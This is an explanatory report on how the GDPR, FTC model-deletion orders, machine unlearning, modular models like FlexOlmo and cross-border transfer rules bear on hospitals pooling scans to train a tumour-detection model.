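If a model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to storing and using the model as well as to training it. The Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, to consider when a model contains personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board rejected the view that a trained model is always anonymous and told authorities to judge each case.

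Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk, for every person whose data went into it, that somebody could extract personal data from the model directly or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities have to consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, the time and the available technology. A model might therefore count as anonymous if only one hospital's staff can use it, but would not if the hospital published it.

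Given what Knolle and colleagues found, a developer could not meet the "every person" standard by showing that attacks fail on average. The developer would have to test the risk to individual patients or train with strong differential privacy. The board mentions membership inference as a risk but does not say how successful an attack must be before the model counts as personal data.

The opinion also considers what happens if the training was unlawful, as it would have been if the developer in case A had used Lyon's scans without a legal basis.

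1. The developer keeps using a model that still contains personal data. The authority decides case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. If the developer relies on legitimate interest, the earlier breach counts against it.
2. Another company takes over the model, which still contains personal data. That company has to check how the developer trained it, for example whether a court or an authority had already found a breach. The greater the risk to patients, the more thorough the check should be.
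3. The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR no longer applies to running the model, so the earlier breach does not make its use unlawful. The developer has to prove that the model is anonymous, and the authority can still act against the original training.

In all three scenarios, the authority can fine the developer or order it to delete the scans it used unlawfully. If deleting only those scans is not possible, the authority can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. It may consider whether retraining would be enough.

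The third scenario matters most for contributors. If the developer could prove that its tumour detector revealed nothing about Lyon's patients, the GDPR would not stop it from licensing the detector to an insurer. Data protection law protects patients from exposure but does little to restrict what an anonymous model is used for.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete models. In 2019 it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms derived from data the firm had collected without proper notice and consent, according to the lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel.

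The best-documented case is Everalbum, which had used photos from its storage app to develop facial recognition. According to the law firm Weil, the FTC ordered the company to delete any models developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app's users. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that Everalbum had 90 days to comply and confirmed in January 2022 that it had deleted the models. Similar settlements followed with the diet company WW and its children's app Kurbo, the education platform Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

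*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law article, separates orders based on how a company got its data from orders based on how it used the model. The Rite Aid order seems to be the second kind, because the company's facial recognition had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Contributors might welcome such orders, since a regulator can object to a harmful use even if the training data was lawful.

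The phrase "in whole or in part" could be harsh on the other members of a pool. If the developer had obtained 50 of the 100,000 scans unlawfully, an order in those words would require it to destroy a model that Munich and Boston had helped to train in good faith. The EDPB's proportionality test leaves more room for retraining. Under either approach, an order comes only after a breach, and it binds the company but not a customer who already has a copy. The public evidence that Everalbum deleted its models is the company's own report.

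### Contracts, servers and sealed hardware

A contract can cover matters no regulator would take up, such as a second model or the terms on which a hospital may leave, but it would not bind a reseller who bought a copy of the model. Public requests are weaker still. Creative Commons has proposed signals that could be used to ask developers to openly release any model trained on a work, but Perry and colleagues point out that these signals bind only developers who choose to honour them.

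The hospitals would have more control if the model stayed on a server. Radiologists would send in a scan and get back an outline of any tumour, without ever having the model file. The operator could log every query, reject requests from an insurer and close an account the same day. Membership inference would still be a risk, because the attack that Knolle and colleagues studied needs only one answer about the target's scan. They therefore recommend strict access controls, differential privacy or both. Whoever runs the server could copy the model, so the hospitals would gain little if the developer ran it.

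Some processors can reduce the need to trust the operator, through a feature called remote attestation. It would work like this:

1. The processor sets aside a sealed area of memory and encrypts it, so that even the owner of the machine cannot read what is inside.
2. When a program starts there, the processor calculates its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
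3. Each hospital checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the version that its reviewers approved.
4. If they match, the hospitals release the key that decrypts the model inside the sealed area.

If the approved program answered only the three hospitals, the developer could not use it to serve an insurer, even if it owned the machine. The hospitals could also split the key into three shares and require all three to restart the program. Lyon could then switch the model off by withholding its share. But doctors in Munich and Boston might be relying on the model, so the hospitals may prefer to require any two of the three shares.

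A fingerprint identifies the program but does not show that it is accurate or fair, so somebody still has to review the code. The hospitals would also have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such processors, especially when they could tamper with the machine itself. Sealing the final model does not help if copies already exist, and ordinary federated training would leave a copy with each hospital unless the hospitals' own computers were sealed too.

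### Removing data from a finished model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer depends on certain data. *Position* (2026), a paper about language models, defines success as matching a model retrained without that data. A model that had unlearned Lyon's scans would therefore lose any skill it could have learned only from them. A developer that deliberately preserves that skill is suppressing or editing the model rather than unlearning the data, though this may still be useful.

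The surest way to remove data's influence from a model is to retrain it without that data. A developer can reduce the computation this takes by dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each part and combining their answers. If the 100,000 scans were in ten equal parts, removing one patient would mean retraining on about 10,000 scans instead of 100,000. But each model would be trained on only a tenth of the data. The method also works better when a patient leaves than when a hospital does. If every part contained some of Lyon's scans, the developer would have to retrain all ten models. If Lyon's scans were kept in separate parts, the developer could drop the models trained on them without retraining the others, but no single model would have been trained on scans from all three hospitals.

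Approximate methods adjust the existing parameters instead. *Lethe* (Chen and Shu, 2026) compared twelve of them with full retraining on medical images. In a test on tissue slides from five hospitals, a model retrained without one hospital's data still classified 78% of that hospital's slides correctly. Several approximate methods came close to this. The crudest method, which trains the model to get the departing hospital's cases wrong, left it no better than chance on any hospital's slides.

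Accuracy was a poor test of whether a model had forgotten the removed images. When outlining bowel growths in those images, the model treated with the crude method scored 0.55 and the retrained model scored 0.56, which would suggest that the first model had forgotten them. But an attack designed to detect whether that model had trained on the images scored 0.77, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

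Removed information can also return. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless later training tends to bring back text that a language model was supposed to have forgotten. *CATA* (2026) found that when categories of data are removed from a model one after another, the earliest ones partly come back. Chen and Shu saw no such problem when whole hospitals left one after another, perhaps because the remaining hospitals had similar data, which left less to recover.

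Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, made image classifiers forget one category, such as birds, and then restored the internal signals linked to it. Most of the models recognised birds again. Even a model retrained without any birds did so, because the retraining started from an older model that had already learned about them from other data. Because the test copies and amplifies signals from the original model, it is better evidence of what the models still represent than of what an outsider could recover. The practical lesson for the hospitals is that retraining removes Lyon's influence only if it starts from a model that was never trained on Lyon's scans.

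### FlexOlmo: a module for each owner

Removal would be much easier if each contributor's influence stayed in a separate part of the model. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built a language model that works this way at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. It is a mixture of experts, a design in which each layer of the model has several alternative modules and a small component called a router decides how much to use each one:

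output = p₁ × M₁(x) + p₂ × M₂(x) + …

Here x is the model's internal representation of a token, M₁(x) is the first module's result and p₁ is the weight that the router gives it. Developers normally train all the modules together on all the data. FlexOlmo's modules can be trained separately:

1. A developer trains a model on public data and gives every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner adds a new module and trains only that module on its own data. The rest of the model stays frozen, so modules from different owners still fit together.
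3. The owner also produces a routing vector, a list of numbers that describes what its data is about. The router uses it to decide when the module is relevant.
4. The developer puts all the modules and vectors into one model, with no further training on anyone's private data.

To leave an owner out, the developer deletes its module and routing vector. Owners can also train at different times, which federated averaging does not allow.

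In a test with public data and three specialist datasets, the public model alone averaged 36.9 across 24 tasks, and FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. A mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much, so keeping the data separate lowered the score by a few points at most. The full version, with one public and seven specialist modules, raised the average over a larger set of tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed at anything else.

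Shi and colleagues also tried to extract training data by giving the model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematical documents. They recovered 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo and 1.6% from a model trained only on the mathematics. A model not trained on the documents still produced 0.1% of them. They advise owners of private data to train their modules with differential privacy.

These are strong results, but the researchers assembled the "private" datasets themselves as stand-ins, so no real owner had anything at risk. Whoever runs the model also decides whether to leave out a module, and anyone who has downloaded all the modules can put it back. Leaving out a module removes all influence of its owner's data only in the basic version. The best scores came after an optional step that adjusted the router on public text chosen for its resemblance to the private data, so a faint trace of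 an owner's data could remain in the router.

The routing vector may also leak information. *MetaMoE* (2026) objects that it reveals the average of an owner's private data, and proposes mixing in public data to disguise it. The objection is somewhat overstated, because the vector starts as that average but changes during training. Still, the average could be revealing if a small hospital had scanned only patients with one rare cancer.

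Other researchers have built on the design. *FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces some of the full-size modules with smaller ones. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) aims to make models cheaper to update, and extends the approach to the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Freezing the shared layers worked badly there, so the researchers let each owner's training change those layers and then averaged the results. Their model scored 49.1, against 50.5 for full retraining on all the data. But every dataset affects the averaged layers, and the researchers trained the router on a sample from each, so deleting one module would no longer remove all of its data's influence.

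### Lyon withdraws

Suppose Lyon leaves a year after training because the developer has licensed the tumour detector to an insurer. If the hospitals used ordinary federated training and agreed no terms for leaving, Lyon can do little more than disconnect its computers. The developer, Munich, Boston and the insurer all have copies of the model. The training was lawful, so a regulator has no obvious reason to order deletion. Lyon's best legal argument would be that the model still contains its patients' personal data, and the developer would respond with tests meant to show that the model is anonymous.

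If the contract gives Lyon the right to have its data removed, retraining is the best way to honour it. Munich and Boston still have 75,000 scans, so if the first training run took ten days, a new one would take about a week. Chen and Shu call retraining prohibitive across many hospitals, but two hospitals should be able to retrain a single imaging model. Their results suggest that losing one hospital need not reduce accuracy much. Approximate unlearning makes more sense for a large chatbot that cost millions of dollars to train. A design like FlexOlmo would let Lyon leave in an afternoon, but Shi and colleagues tested it only on language, and Lyon's module would learn from only 25,000 scans.

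None of these methods would get the insurer's copy back, so the most important decision comes before training. The hospitals should keep the model on a server run by someone other than the developer, under a contract that forbids copies. The contract should also require the operator to record which hospitals' scans went into each version, and to delete old versions once a replacement has passed its tests. Doctors would have to keep using the old version until then, because withdrawing a tumour detector overnight could harm patients.

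The developer will probably resist a right to removal, since a hospital could use it to force the developer to replace its product at any time. A fixed retraining date each year would be a reasonable compromise. Lyon might wait up to twelve months for a model trained without its scans, but the developer's customers would know when to expect a new version.

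## What does the GDPR let a training pool do?

An annual retraining date is worth negotiating only if the GDPR allows the hospitals to train the model. To check this, the lawyers for Munich and Lyon would first ask whether the developer would receive any personal data.

### Is a coded scan personal data?

Suppose Lyon takes the name off a scan, labels it L-20417 and keeps the list that matches codes to patients. The scan is still personal data for Lyon, because its staff can look up the code. The developer doesn't have the list, so it is less clear whether the scan is personal data for the developer.

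The Court of Justice of the EU considered a similar question in *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked the former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments. It replaced their names with codes, kept the key to the codes, and sent some of the comments to the accountancy firm Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would see what they wrote. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, and the SRB went to court.

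The Court ruled that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. If Deloitte had no realistic way of finding out who had written a comment, the comment might not be personal data in Deloitte's hands. The agency still had to tell people about Deloitte, because the duty to name recipients applies when an organisation collects data, and the comments were personal data for the agency then. By the same reasoning, Lyon would have to tell new patients about the developer even if the developer could never identify them. Lyon would normally have to tell patients whose scans it already holds before the new use began.

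The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the EU's data protection authorities, build on the judgment. The draft was open for comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). As with a trained model, the risk that the developer could identify a patient would have to be insignificant. A law against identifying people can make the risk insignificant, but a ban in a contract counts for less, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026). Lyon therefore could not settle the matter by having the developer promise not to identify patients.

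The developer's role matters as much as its technical abilities. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that sends coded records to a research institute, which decides for itself what to do with them. Whether those records are personal data for the institute depends on whether it could find out who the patients are. But if an agency analyses customer records on a retailer's instructions, the retailer's knowledge counts for both. So if the developer in case A trains only as the hospitals instruct, the coded scans are personal data for the developer too, even though it cannot read the codes.

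So the GDPR binds the developer more firmly the more control the hospitals keep over it. An independent developer holding scans that were anonymous to it would have no GDPR duties to the patients, and the hospitals would have to replace those duties with contract terms. The hospitals should therefore be wary of advice that treats anonymity as the goal.

The EDPB proposes three tests for anonymity, which it calls No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data is anonymous if it passes all three, which roughly means that nobody could isolate one person's record, link it to other information or infer something about a person from it. If the data fails any of them, the hospital has to examine more closely whether somebody could single out a patient.

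Detailed individual records are the hardest to make anonymous. Suppose each of Lyon's 25,000 scans, taken over two years, comes with the patient's age, sex and month of the scan. With 80 possible ages, two sexes and 24 months, there are 3,840 combinations, and on average six or seven patients share each one. Some patients will be the only one with their combination, such as a man of 89 scanned one August, and a developer's employee who knew him could find his scan. If Lyon gave only ten-year age bands and the quarter, there would be 128 combinations with about 195 patients in each. This would not help if the patient could be identified from the image itself, and software can reconstruct a face from a detailed head scan.

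With federated training, Lyon doesn't send scans to the developer, but it still uses personal data when it trains on its own computers. It needs a legal basis for that, whatever the developer receives.

### Who answers for the pool?

If the developer is only the hospitals' processor, the three hospitals are joint controllers, because they decide together how to use the scans. If the hospitals and the developer plan the model together and will all use it, all four are probably joint controllers. If each hospital hands over scans for the developer's own product, each hospital is responsible for its own handover, and the developer is responsible for what it does with the scans afterwards.

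An organisation can be a joint controller without having access to the data. In a 2018 case that the EDPB cites, the Court of Justice held that a German training company was jointly responsible with Facebook for data on visitors to its Facebook page, although it saw only anonymous statistics. A developer that chose the purpose of a federated training run and wrote its program could likewise be a joint controller without seeing the data. A trustee or cooperative that decides which projects go ahead is probably a controller too.

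Joint controllers have to agree who does what, such as who answers patients' requests, and tell patients the essentials of the agreement. Patients can still exercise their rights against any of the controllers and claim full compensation from any one of them. If the developer's server leaked scans and a patient from Lyon won €2,000, the Munich hospital might have to pay the whole sum and then recover the others' shares, unless it could prove it was in no way responsible for the leak. A hospital therefore has reason to care about its partners' security as well as its own.

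Members are jointly responsible only for the steps they decide on together. The Court held in 2019 that an online clothes shop with a Facebook "Like" button was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it later. Likewise, Munich would not be responsible for how Lyon's radiologists use Lyon's scans in ordinary care. The EDPB wants research partners to write down who is responsible for what, especially if several of them draft the research plan (*Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*, 2026).

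### Two conditions for health data

A private company that joins a pool will usually choose between consent and legitimate interest. Consent gives people the most say but leaves the pool with less data. If Lyon wrote to 25,000 patients, 15,000 replied and 13,500 agreed, it would lose almost half its scans. The remaining scans would also underrepresent the oldest and sickest patients, who are less likely to answer a letter.

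A company relying on legitimate interest does not have to write to people for their consent. It has to identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data for it, and check that people's own interests do not outweigh it. The company fails the second step if it uses 25,000 scans when 5,000, or properly anonymous ones, would be enough. People can object afterwards, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The EDPB accepts that research can be a legitimate interest whether or not it is commercial, and that genuine research often carries significant weight against people's own interests. It had already accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that the same basis can cover training an AI model.

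Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks, and many European hospitals are public bodies. These hospitals would normally rely on a public task, which a law has to define. The EDPB lists a provision of the French Research Code among the national laws intended to provide such a basis for research. Private bodies can also rely on a public task if the law covers them.

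Scans also need one of the exceptions in Article 9 for health data. Legitimate interest is not among them, so on its own it could support a pool of delivery addresses but not a pool of scans. The two main exceptions for the hospitals are the patient's explicit consent and a national or EU law that permits research with suitable safeguards. Germany's federal data protection act, for example, allows research on health data without consent if the researchers' interest substantially outweighs the patient's. Countries may add conditions for health data, so Munich and Lyon could need different paperwork for the same model. From 2029, a permit under the European Health Data Space should give them a common legal route.

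### From diagnosis to training

The hospitals took the scans to diagnose patients, so they also have to deal with purpose limitation. If neither consent nor a specific law covers the new use, Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging whether it is compatible with the old one. For a scan from Lyon, they would work like this:

1. The link between the purposes. Lyon took the scan to look for a tumour in one patient, and the model would look for tumours in others. This is a close link. Setting insurance premiums would be a remote one.
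2. The context, especially the relationship between the person and the organisation. The patient was scanned because a doctor advised it, and she expects confidentiality. She may expect the hospital to learn from past cases, but hardly expects an American software company to do so.
3. The nature of the data. It is health data, which counts against reuse.
4. The possible consequences for the person. They are small if only hospitals use the model, although an attacker might work out that she was a patient in Lyon. They are larger if an insurer can buy the model.
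5. The safeguards. Codes in place of names, encryption and training on the hospital's own computers all count in favour.

The GDPR gives these factors no fixed weights. A tumour detector for hospitals, trained on coded scans that stay where they are, would probably pass, though a regulator could reasonably worry about the second and third factors. The developer's proposed second model, which predicts how long patients will live, has a weaker link to diagnosis and could do patients more harm. It would probably fail if the developer plans to sell it outside health care.

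### When training counts as research

The hospitals don't have to weigh the five factors if the training is scientific research. Under Article 5 of the GDPR, research is presumed compatible with the purpose the data was first collected for, as long as the researchers apply suitable safeguards. The EDPB's draft guidelines of April 2026 list six indicators of genuine research, to stop companies from calling any analysis research.

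1. The work is methodical. The team has a research plan and a hypothesis, for example that a model trained at three hospitals finds small tumours that a single hospital's model misses. At an early stage, a stated aim is enough.
2. It follows the ethical standards of its field, including oversight.
3. Others can check it. The team shares its results, normally by publishing them, though it may protect trade secrets.
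4. The researchers are qualified and independent. They choose their questions and methods and are free to publish, even if they work for a company.
5. It aims to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing. It may also aim to make money.
6. It could contribute something new, or apply existing knowledge in a new way.

A project that meets all six is presumed to be research. If one is missing, the controller has to explain why the work is still research. In the EDPB's examples, a retailer that studies its customers' purchases to plan its marketing does not qualify. An AI start-up does qualify if it investigates bias in AI models with a university, submits to ethical review and publishes a peer-reviewed paper, and it may still use the results commercially.

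The developer in case A could copy the start-up by writing a protocol with Lyon's researchers, asking an ethics committee to approve it, publishing how well the model works and then selling the model. This would cost little for a company with real scientists, and patients would gain published results. But none of the six indicators directly concerns who may use the finished model, so an ethics committee would have to raise that question on its own initiative.

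The presumption also covers the handover, so if Lyon gives scans to the developer for the developer's own research, neither has to run the compatibility test. But if the hospitals collect scans for research and the developer later wants to reuse them to tune a commercial product, the five factors apply again.

Research status also allows longer storage. The hospitals could keep the pooled scans after finishing the first model if they can name a reasonably foreseeable area of future work, such as detecting tumours in the same organ. Naming only "scientific research" in general would not be enough, and they would have to review regularly whether they still needed the scans.

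### Why compatibility is not enough

Even if the new purpose is compatible with the old one, the hospitals still need a legal basis and, for health data, an exception under Article 9. The GDPR's preamble makes this less clear by saying that a compatible use needs no legal basis separate from the one that allowed the collection. A researcher could read that as permission to go ahead.

The EDPB reads it more narrowly, holding that a controller may often be able to rely on the original basis but must check that it suits the new use. A public task or a legitimate interest will often cover research, but consent often does not, because a patient who agreed to one study has not agreed to the next.

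One of the EDPB's examples is a research institute that collects public social media posts to study how people write a dialect. The institute later wants to use the posts to develop a spelling app for another research project. It can skip the compatibility test because compatibility is presumed, but it has to weigh its legitimate interest against the writers' interests again. The presumption counts in its favour in that weighing.

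The check is stricter for scans. A hospital usually handles them under the Article 9 exception for diagnosis and treatment, which does not cover training a model for later patients. For that, the hospital would need explicit consent or a research law it can rely on. The EDPB's reading is safer to follow, because the preamble only helps to interpret the GDPR and cannot override Article 9.

### What patients can agree to

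Consent has to be freely given. A hospital may ask for a single consent to treatment and research if the two are interrelated, as in a clinical trial, but it may not refuse a scan to a patient who declines to join an unrelated study. According to the EDPB, being a patient does not in itself prevent someone from consenting freely. However, if an illness severely affects a patient's capacity to decide, the hospital should not rely on her consent. For a brain tumour model, this could exclude some of the patients with the most damaging tumours, whose data the model needs most. In such cases, it would be better to rely on a national research law.

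Consent must also be specific, which is difficult when a pool may be used to train models that nobody has planned yet. For research, the EDPB accepts two ways of dealing with this problem.

With broad consent, a patient agrees to an area of research, such as oncology, because "scientific research" alone is too vague. For each project, the controller has to judge whether it falls within that area and within what patients would reasonably expect, if possible after consulting groups that represent them. The survival model might count as oncology, but patients who agreed to cancer research would not expect the hospital to help an insurer.

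Dynamic consent means asking participants again for each project, or each stage of a project. It suits researchers who are in regular contact with participants. Lyon has 25,000 patients who each had one scan, and it would lose some of them every time it asked. Broad and dynamic consent can be combined by using broad consent by default and asking again for anything it doesn't cover.

Broad consent tells patients less, so the EDPB expects safeguards to compensate. Its example is a network of university hospitals that makes treatment records available through a federated database. Patients consent to research in a range of named medical disciplines. An independent body reviews each project, an ethics committee must approve it, and the network publishes every project on a website and in a newsletter. Each consent covers the records of the next five years, after which the hospital asks again.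 Munich and Lyon need something close to this and could use it as a template.

When a patient withdraws consent, the hospital must stop using the data, delete or anonymise it unless the hospital has another lawful basis for keeping it, and confirm to the patient that it has done so. If a patient withdrew in March and the hospitals retrained the model every January, the next version would be trained without her scan, but the current version would stay in use.

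### Can a trustee or cooperative consent for others?

Neither a trustee nor a cooperative's majority can consent for patients, because the GDPR defines consent as an expression of the person's own wishes. Parents can consent for young children in some situations, and national law may let relatives or guardians decide for patients who cannot decide for themselves, but no similar exception exists for competent adults.

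A patient might instead authorise a trustee to agree to projects on her behalf. No EU court seems to have ruled on whether such consent is valid. To be specific and informed, the authorisation would have to describe the kinds of projects the trustee could accept, which would make it little different from broad consent. It is safer for patients to give broad consent themselves and for the trustee to decide only which of the projects covered by that consent go ahead.

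The EDPB lists an "independent data trustee" among the possible safeguards for broad consent. By this the EDPB means a neutral intermediary between the holder and the user of data. That is a weaker role than the one Delacroix and Lawrence had in mind, in which the trustee must be loyal to patients. The hospitals could appoint a trustee whose deed requires both neutrality and loyalty to patients.

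If the pool relies on a research law instead of consent, the trustee or cooperative can decide for everyone, subject to patients' right to object. Its approval would be useful evidence of safeguards, but it would not replace the legal basis.

### The fight over the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing several of these rules in its Digital Omnibus. The law firm Osborne Clarke welcomed the parts on AI for adding legal certainty and did not see them as a fundamental change of policy. EU governments then removed most of the proposal and, in October 2026, brought some of it back.

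| Issue | Commission, November 2025 | Council, spring 2026 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Depends on whether the holder can identify the person | Change deleted | Existing definition stays |
| Pseudonymised data | Commission may set criteria | Power deleted, guidance left to the EDPB | New Article 25a |
| Legitimate interest for AI | New Article 88c | Article deleted | Returns as Article 88 bis |
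| Sensitive data in AI training | New exception in Article 9 | Amended | Exception for leftover data only |

The regulators influenced the first round of negotiations. In February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS argued that the Commission should not decide what counts as personal data after pseudonymisation, because that affects the scope of the whole law (IAPP, *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*). The governments' first compromise, dated 20 February, deleted both the new definition of personal data and the Commission's power (Agence Europe, *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*). In April the governments also rejected Article 88c, which the regulators had supported on condition that it came with safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026).

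The compromise text dismayed supporters of the reform. In its comments in early June, Denmark told the other governments that it could accept each change individually but that together they left little simplification, particularly for AI. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package had moved in entirely the wrong direction.

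The mandate of 21 October 2026 (document ST 14756/26) met some of these complaints. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out its main points. Article 88 bis would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, subject to the usual balancing test. Health data and other special category data could be present in training data only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

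Article 25a would write much of *EDPS v SRB* into the GDPR. Pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a recipient that could not identify the people in it. It would become personal data again if that recipient passed it to someone who could. Anyone who handled the data on another's behalf would still be subject to the GDPR.

### Would the new text remove the limits on AI training?

noyb, the privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the mandate a "digital expropriation". In *AI* (2026), it argues that using personal data in the context of AI would become lawful automatically, even for people who had never been customers of an AI company and for messages they wrote decades ago. It adds that the promised safeguards, such as the right to object, already exist. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* makes a more cautious version of the argument, that a special rule for AI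 could create a presumption that large-scale reuse is acceptable.

The law firm Noerr argues in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* (2026) that the Commission's original idea of judging identifiability from each holder's position is right in principle. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* makes the strongest case for an exception for leftover sensitive data. It argues that anyone who gathers text on a vast scale will collect some health details by accident, so a strict reading of Article 9 would make large-scale training permanently unlawful. It also argues that the legitimate interest article would clarify the law without transforming it. White reported that the Irish minister Thomas Byrne, whose government chaired the October negotiations, expects the reform to reduce companies' costs.

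noyb overstates its case by calling such uses automatically lawful, because the balancing test would remain. It also says that Germany supported the mandate, although Germany voted against it according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. But EDRi's worry is reasonable. A company that can point to an article naming AI will start from a stronger position in any dispute, and regulators may find it harder to rule that people's interests outweigh the company's. How much this matters will depend on whether regulators demand real balancing tests, with evidence that the company needs the data and has considered who could be harmed.

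The safeguards may offer slightly more protection than noyb suggests. On Cornelißen's reading, the right to object would apply to every use of personal data for AI, whatever the legal basis. At present it mainly covers uses based on a public task or legitimate interest. Customers could therefore object for the first time when a company trains on their data because its contract with them requires it.

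The reform would change less for the tumour detector than either side implies. The hospitals collect health data on purpose, so the exception for leftover data would not apply, and they would still need explicit consent or a research law. Article 25a could help a developer that received coded scans for its own research, but the Court's judgment already provides much of that help. The three developers in case B are closer to the companies the governments had in mind, because they collect health data by accident when users mention illnesses in their messages.

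Negotiations on a final text must wait for the European Parliament's position, due in February 2027. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that tracks them. Liberties, a civil liberties network, warned in June that the Parliament might be more willing than the governments to weaken protections. Munich and Lyon would do best to plan under the current law and start asking new patients for broad consent now, because every version so far would keep explicit consent as a valid route.

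## What changes when a pool crosses a border?

The hospitals in Munich and Lyon could have their patients' consent to train the tumour model and still break the law by sending a scan to Boston. Chapter V of the GDPR requires a separate legal ground for sending personal data out of the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The two hospitals can exchange scans with each other without this separate ground because data can move freely within the EEA, according to the CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection authority. The transfer rules exist because a company outside the EEA may be beyond the reach of European regulators, and its government may be able to demand the data.

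### Legal routes out of the EEA

The simplest route is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have one. The decision for the United States covers only organisations that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework.

Without an adequacy decision, most exporters use standard contractual clauses, a contract that the Commission wrote and that the parties may add to but not contradict. Patients can enforce many of its terms against the foreign recipient, although they never signed it. The recipient may use the data only for the purposes of the transfer, with a few exceptions such as the patient's prior consent. This would help the hospitals in case A. If their contract gave training a tumour detector as the only purpose, the developer would need the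 patients' consent to use the scans for its own survival model.

A contract does not bind a foreign government. In 2020 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that exporters using the clauses must check whether the recipient's national law would let it keep its promises. The EDPB's *Recommendations 01/2020* (2021) break this check into steps. The exporter works out where the data goes, identifies the legal route for the transfer, studies the law and practice of the receiving country, adds safeguards if needed and reviews the result from time to time. If no safeguard is good enough, the exporter must not send the data. The EDPB accepts coding as an effective safeguard if only the exporter has the key and foreign authorities could not identify people without it. Coded chest scans might pass this test more easily than head scans, because software can reconstruct a face from a head scan.

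Certification is a newer route. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 15/2026 on the Europrivacy certification criteria* (2026), adopted in April, a company outside the EEA can earn the Europrivacy seal and then receive data from European exporters. An auditor first checks the company's security, procedures and written analysis of local law, using fake data if necessary, because no transfer may start before certification. The company also signs a contract with each exporter. It must accept inspections by European regulators, let patients enforce the rules against it, and return or delete the data if it loses the certificate.

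The seal is open only to companies that the GDPR does not already cover, and the certifier must refuse it if the audited work involves joint controllers. The Boston hospital could not get the seal because it would decide jointly with Munich and Lyon how to use the scans. The developer probably could if it acted only as the hospitals' processor.

The GDPR also has exceptions for specific situations. For example, a patient can explicitly agree to a transfer after the hospital has explained the risks, which suits someone who wants a second opinion from a doctor in Boston. The EDPB interprets these exceptions narrowly, so they are a poor basis for a pool that sends 25,000 scans and retrains every year.

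### How secure is the Data Privacy Framework?

American companies join the framework by publicly promising to follow its privacy principles, a promise the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce. More than 3,700 organisations took part in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The FTC has little power over non-profits, so a non-profit hospital in Boston generally could not join, even if the developer did.

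The Court of Justice struck down the framework's two predecessors in 2015 and 2020, after complaints by Max Schrems about American surveillance. In 2022 the United States responded with an executive order that limited surveillance and provided for a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. The Commission adopted its adequacy decision in July 2023.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The court dismissed the whole case on 3 September 2025. Clifford Chance's *Transatlantic data transfers* (2025) explains that the court based its ruling on the view that American protection has to be substantially equivalent to the EU's but not identical. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October.

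*Case C-703/25 P* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) sets out the grounds of Latombe's appeal. He argues that the rules for appointing and dismissing the Review Court's judges do not make them independent, and that the court is not a tribunal "previously established by law". He also objects that American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation from a judge or independent body, and that the president can secretly update the list of permitted objectives. The General Court had found that court review after bulk collection was enough. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, called the framework politically fragile and noted that the Court of Justice had yet to test it. Duball reported that the appeal was still pending in November 2026.

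On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove FTC commissioners without cause. This also creates a problem for the European Commission's adequacy decision, which had relied on the commissioners' protection from dismissal. Talus (2026), writing as chair of the EDPB in the letter *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, asked the European Commission to assess the consequences. She pointed out that the existence of an independent supervisory authority is one of the factors the GDPR requires it to consider.

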